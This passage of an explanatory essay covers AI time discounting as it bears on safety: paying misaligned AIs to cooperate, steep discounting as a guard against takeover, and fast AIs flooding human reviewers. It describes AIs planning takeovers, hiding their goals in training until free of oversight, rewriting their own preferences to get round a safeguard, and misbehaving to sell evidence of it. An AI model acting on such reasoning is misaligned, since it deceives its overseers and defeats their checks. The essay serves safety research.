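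In Redwood Research's main example, the developer donates money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money stays invested until people can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal, perhaps with much better tools than they have now. If the AI values the payment at 2% of what it would gain by taking over and thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving it, the deal is worth 1.2% of that gain, which is more than a 1% chance of a successful takeover is worth. If it thinks it has only a 10% chance of being paid, the payment has to be worth more than 10% of that gain.

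Redwood Research acknowledges that delayed payment is a problem for an AI with a high discount rate. Suppose the foundation invests $1 million at 5% and pays out after ten years. To an AI that discounts at 3% per calendar year, the payment is worth about $1.2 million today. To an AI that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human and discounts at 3% per subjective year, it is worth practically nothing if the AI runs continuously, because the wait would last 10,000 subjective years. An em in that position could sell its claim to the payment, but AIs can't legally own property or enforce contracts.

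The problem largely disappears if the AI is switched off until the payment is due. Redwood Research already suggests storing the AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a stored model experiences no delay. The AI would still have to trust people to keep their promise for ten calendar years, and being switched off doesn't reduce that risk.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests offering influence over the future to ambitious, patient AIs and short-term benefits to AIs that care mostly about the present. It also favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, because they require less trust. Evidence of misbehaviour suits such deals because researchers can often check it at once, whereas they can't quickly verify a promise never to seize power. If AI progress is very fast, though, there may be little time between when deals are unnecessary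 and when no deal that humans could reasonably offer would be enough.

There is little experimental evidence, and it is mixed. Transformer describes a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Claude 3 Opus could object to a task it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection on to Fish. Repeating the test with donations due in a week or in ten years would show whether delay matters to such a model. Payments could also backfire, since an AI might misbehave to sell the evidence.

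### Steep discounting as a safeguard

If patience makes an AI dangerous, designers could try to build an impatient one. A proposal on LessWrong would make early test versions of a powerful AI discount the future much faster than people do, then lower the discount rate as the designers gained confidence. Its example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A ten-minute phone call might start a plan that produced octillions of paperclips in six months, but the AI would discount those paperclips so heavily that it wouldn't make the call.

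The proposal included a rough estimate of how short the half-life should be. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter, so taking over the world might be worth around 10³⁰ paperclips. That is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so a takeover 100 half-lives away is worth only about one paperclip today. An AI with a half-life of one second would ignore any takeover that needed much more than 100 seconds.

Short horizons might also protect against deception during training. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that an AI would hide its real goals during training only if it cared more about what it could achieve after escaping oversight than about what it could achieve before. Because training takes so long, this would require a very long horizon, and making a short-sighted model's goals slightly longer-term wouldn't make hiding them worthwhile. Others doubt that an AI could become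 very capable without acquiring long-term goals, since planning far ahead is useful for so many tasks.

One reply to the LessWrong proposal was that an AI will start even a very long plan if it gives up nothing by starting. Another was that a series of short plans can do great harm. If the same actions produce both paperclips and power, the AI gains power without having to wait for anything. The discount rate protects us only if the AI has to give up paperclips now to gain power, and if that power grows at a lower rate than the AI discounts the future.

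Speed weakens the safeguard further. Suppose a takeover needs ten subjective years of thought and 30 calendar days of physical work, and the AI ignores plans that take more than 100 half-lives.

| Speed-up (k) | Time the plan takes | Limit if the half-life is one wall-clock day | Limit if the half-life is one subjective day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 years | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 | about 34 days | 100 days | 2.4 hours |

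With a discount half-life of one wall-clock day, the AI rejects the plan at human speed but accepts it at k = 1,000. If the half-life is one subjective day, it rejects the plan at both speeds.

The same is true of gaining power gradually. If an AI can double its power with 100 subjective days of research, the doubling takes 2.4 hours at k = 1,000. The AI should then invest in power before making paperclips if its half-life is one wall-clock day, but not if its half-life is one subjective day. If power depends on factories that take a month to double, it should not invest in either case.

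The shape of the discount curve matters too. A hyperbolic discounter knows that its later self will break its plans, and Miller and Yampolskiy show how an AI could prevent this by changing its own preferences. If its original weight on a benefit t days away is 1/(1 + t), it can switch to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. Its later self then makes the choices that it would have wanted at the start. This also makes it more patient. On the day of the change, a one-day delay halves the value of an immediate benefit. After 1,000 days, the same delay lowers it by only 0.1%. If the days are subjective, an AI at k = 1,000 gets there in one calendar day. A designer who relied on steep hyperbolic discounting could lose the safeguard almost at once, whereas an exponential discounter has no such reason to change.

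Steep discounting also makes an AI care little about harms that come later. In the LessWrong discussion, someone imagined an AI that throws a brick because it wants to throw one, without caring that the brick will hit a person two seconds later. Threats of future punishment and offers of future payment would have little effect on such an AI.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs that care only about the reward for what they are doing at the moment are easier to satisfy and to defend against than AIs that want to control the world. But Redwood Research still expects vastly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk of humans losing control.

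The philosopher Elliott Thornley has explored a different safeguard, an agent with no preference about when people shut it down. Such an agent could care about the quality of its work without caring how long it ran. But theorems show that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents will rarely lack such a preference.

### Choosing a clock and a speed

For an AI that has to wait for human approval, these arguments favour stating its discount rate in clock time. At 3% per calendar year, a 30-day wait for permission barely reduces the value it places on the outcome, however fast it thinks, and it still cares about harms a year away. The objection is that the same AI could also be willing to wait thirty years for a chance to seize power.

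A higher discount rate on clock time avoids some of this conflict. With a half-life of one calendar year, a benefit 30 days away keeps 94% of its weight, while one 30 years away keeps about a billionth. But this protects only against plans that have to be slow, because the 34-day takeover would lose just 6% or so of its value.

Discounting in clock units also requires a reliable clock. Miller and Yampolskiy note that relativity gives an AI no absolute measure of elapsed time, and that an AI bound by its earlier self's wishes might travel near the speed of light to change how much time had passed for it. A more immediate worry is that today's language models have access to the time only if someone provides it.

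Designers could also reduce what an AI loses by waiting for approval. The AI could work on other projects or pause while it waits, and its developers could avoid penalising late results or replacing it because it stopped to ask. In the earlier choice between a drastic option and a careful one, being able to work on other projects during the wait was enough to make the careful option better at every speed.

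If waiting were easy for an AI, however, it could overwhelm the people who approve its requests. An AI at k = 1,000 that asked one question per subjective day would ask 1,000 per calendar day, so a single reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each. The reviewer might soon approve requests without reading them. Pausing would also make it easier for a hostile AI to wait for decades.

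In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson suggests leaving long-term choices to slower ems. This conflicts with the view that minds discount by clock time, because if every mind discounts at 3% per calendar year, slowing one down does not make it care more about the distant future.

Hanson also considers giving power to organisations that plan further ahead than people do, and expects some readers to object to powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of people alive at the time. Hanson admits this "gives me pause", but thinks requiring their preferences to match would mean neglecting the future for as long as ordinary people discount it.

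A slow decision-maker would also depend heavily on faster minds. A director running at a hundredth of human speed experiences one subjective day in 100 calendar days, while an adviser at k = 1,000 experiences about 274 years. The director would have to rely on the adviser's summary of events, and a decision might be out of date before the director finished making it.
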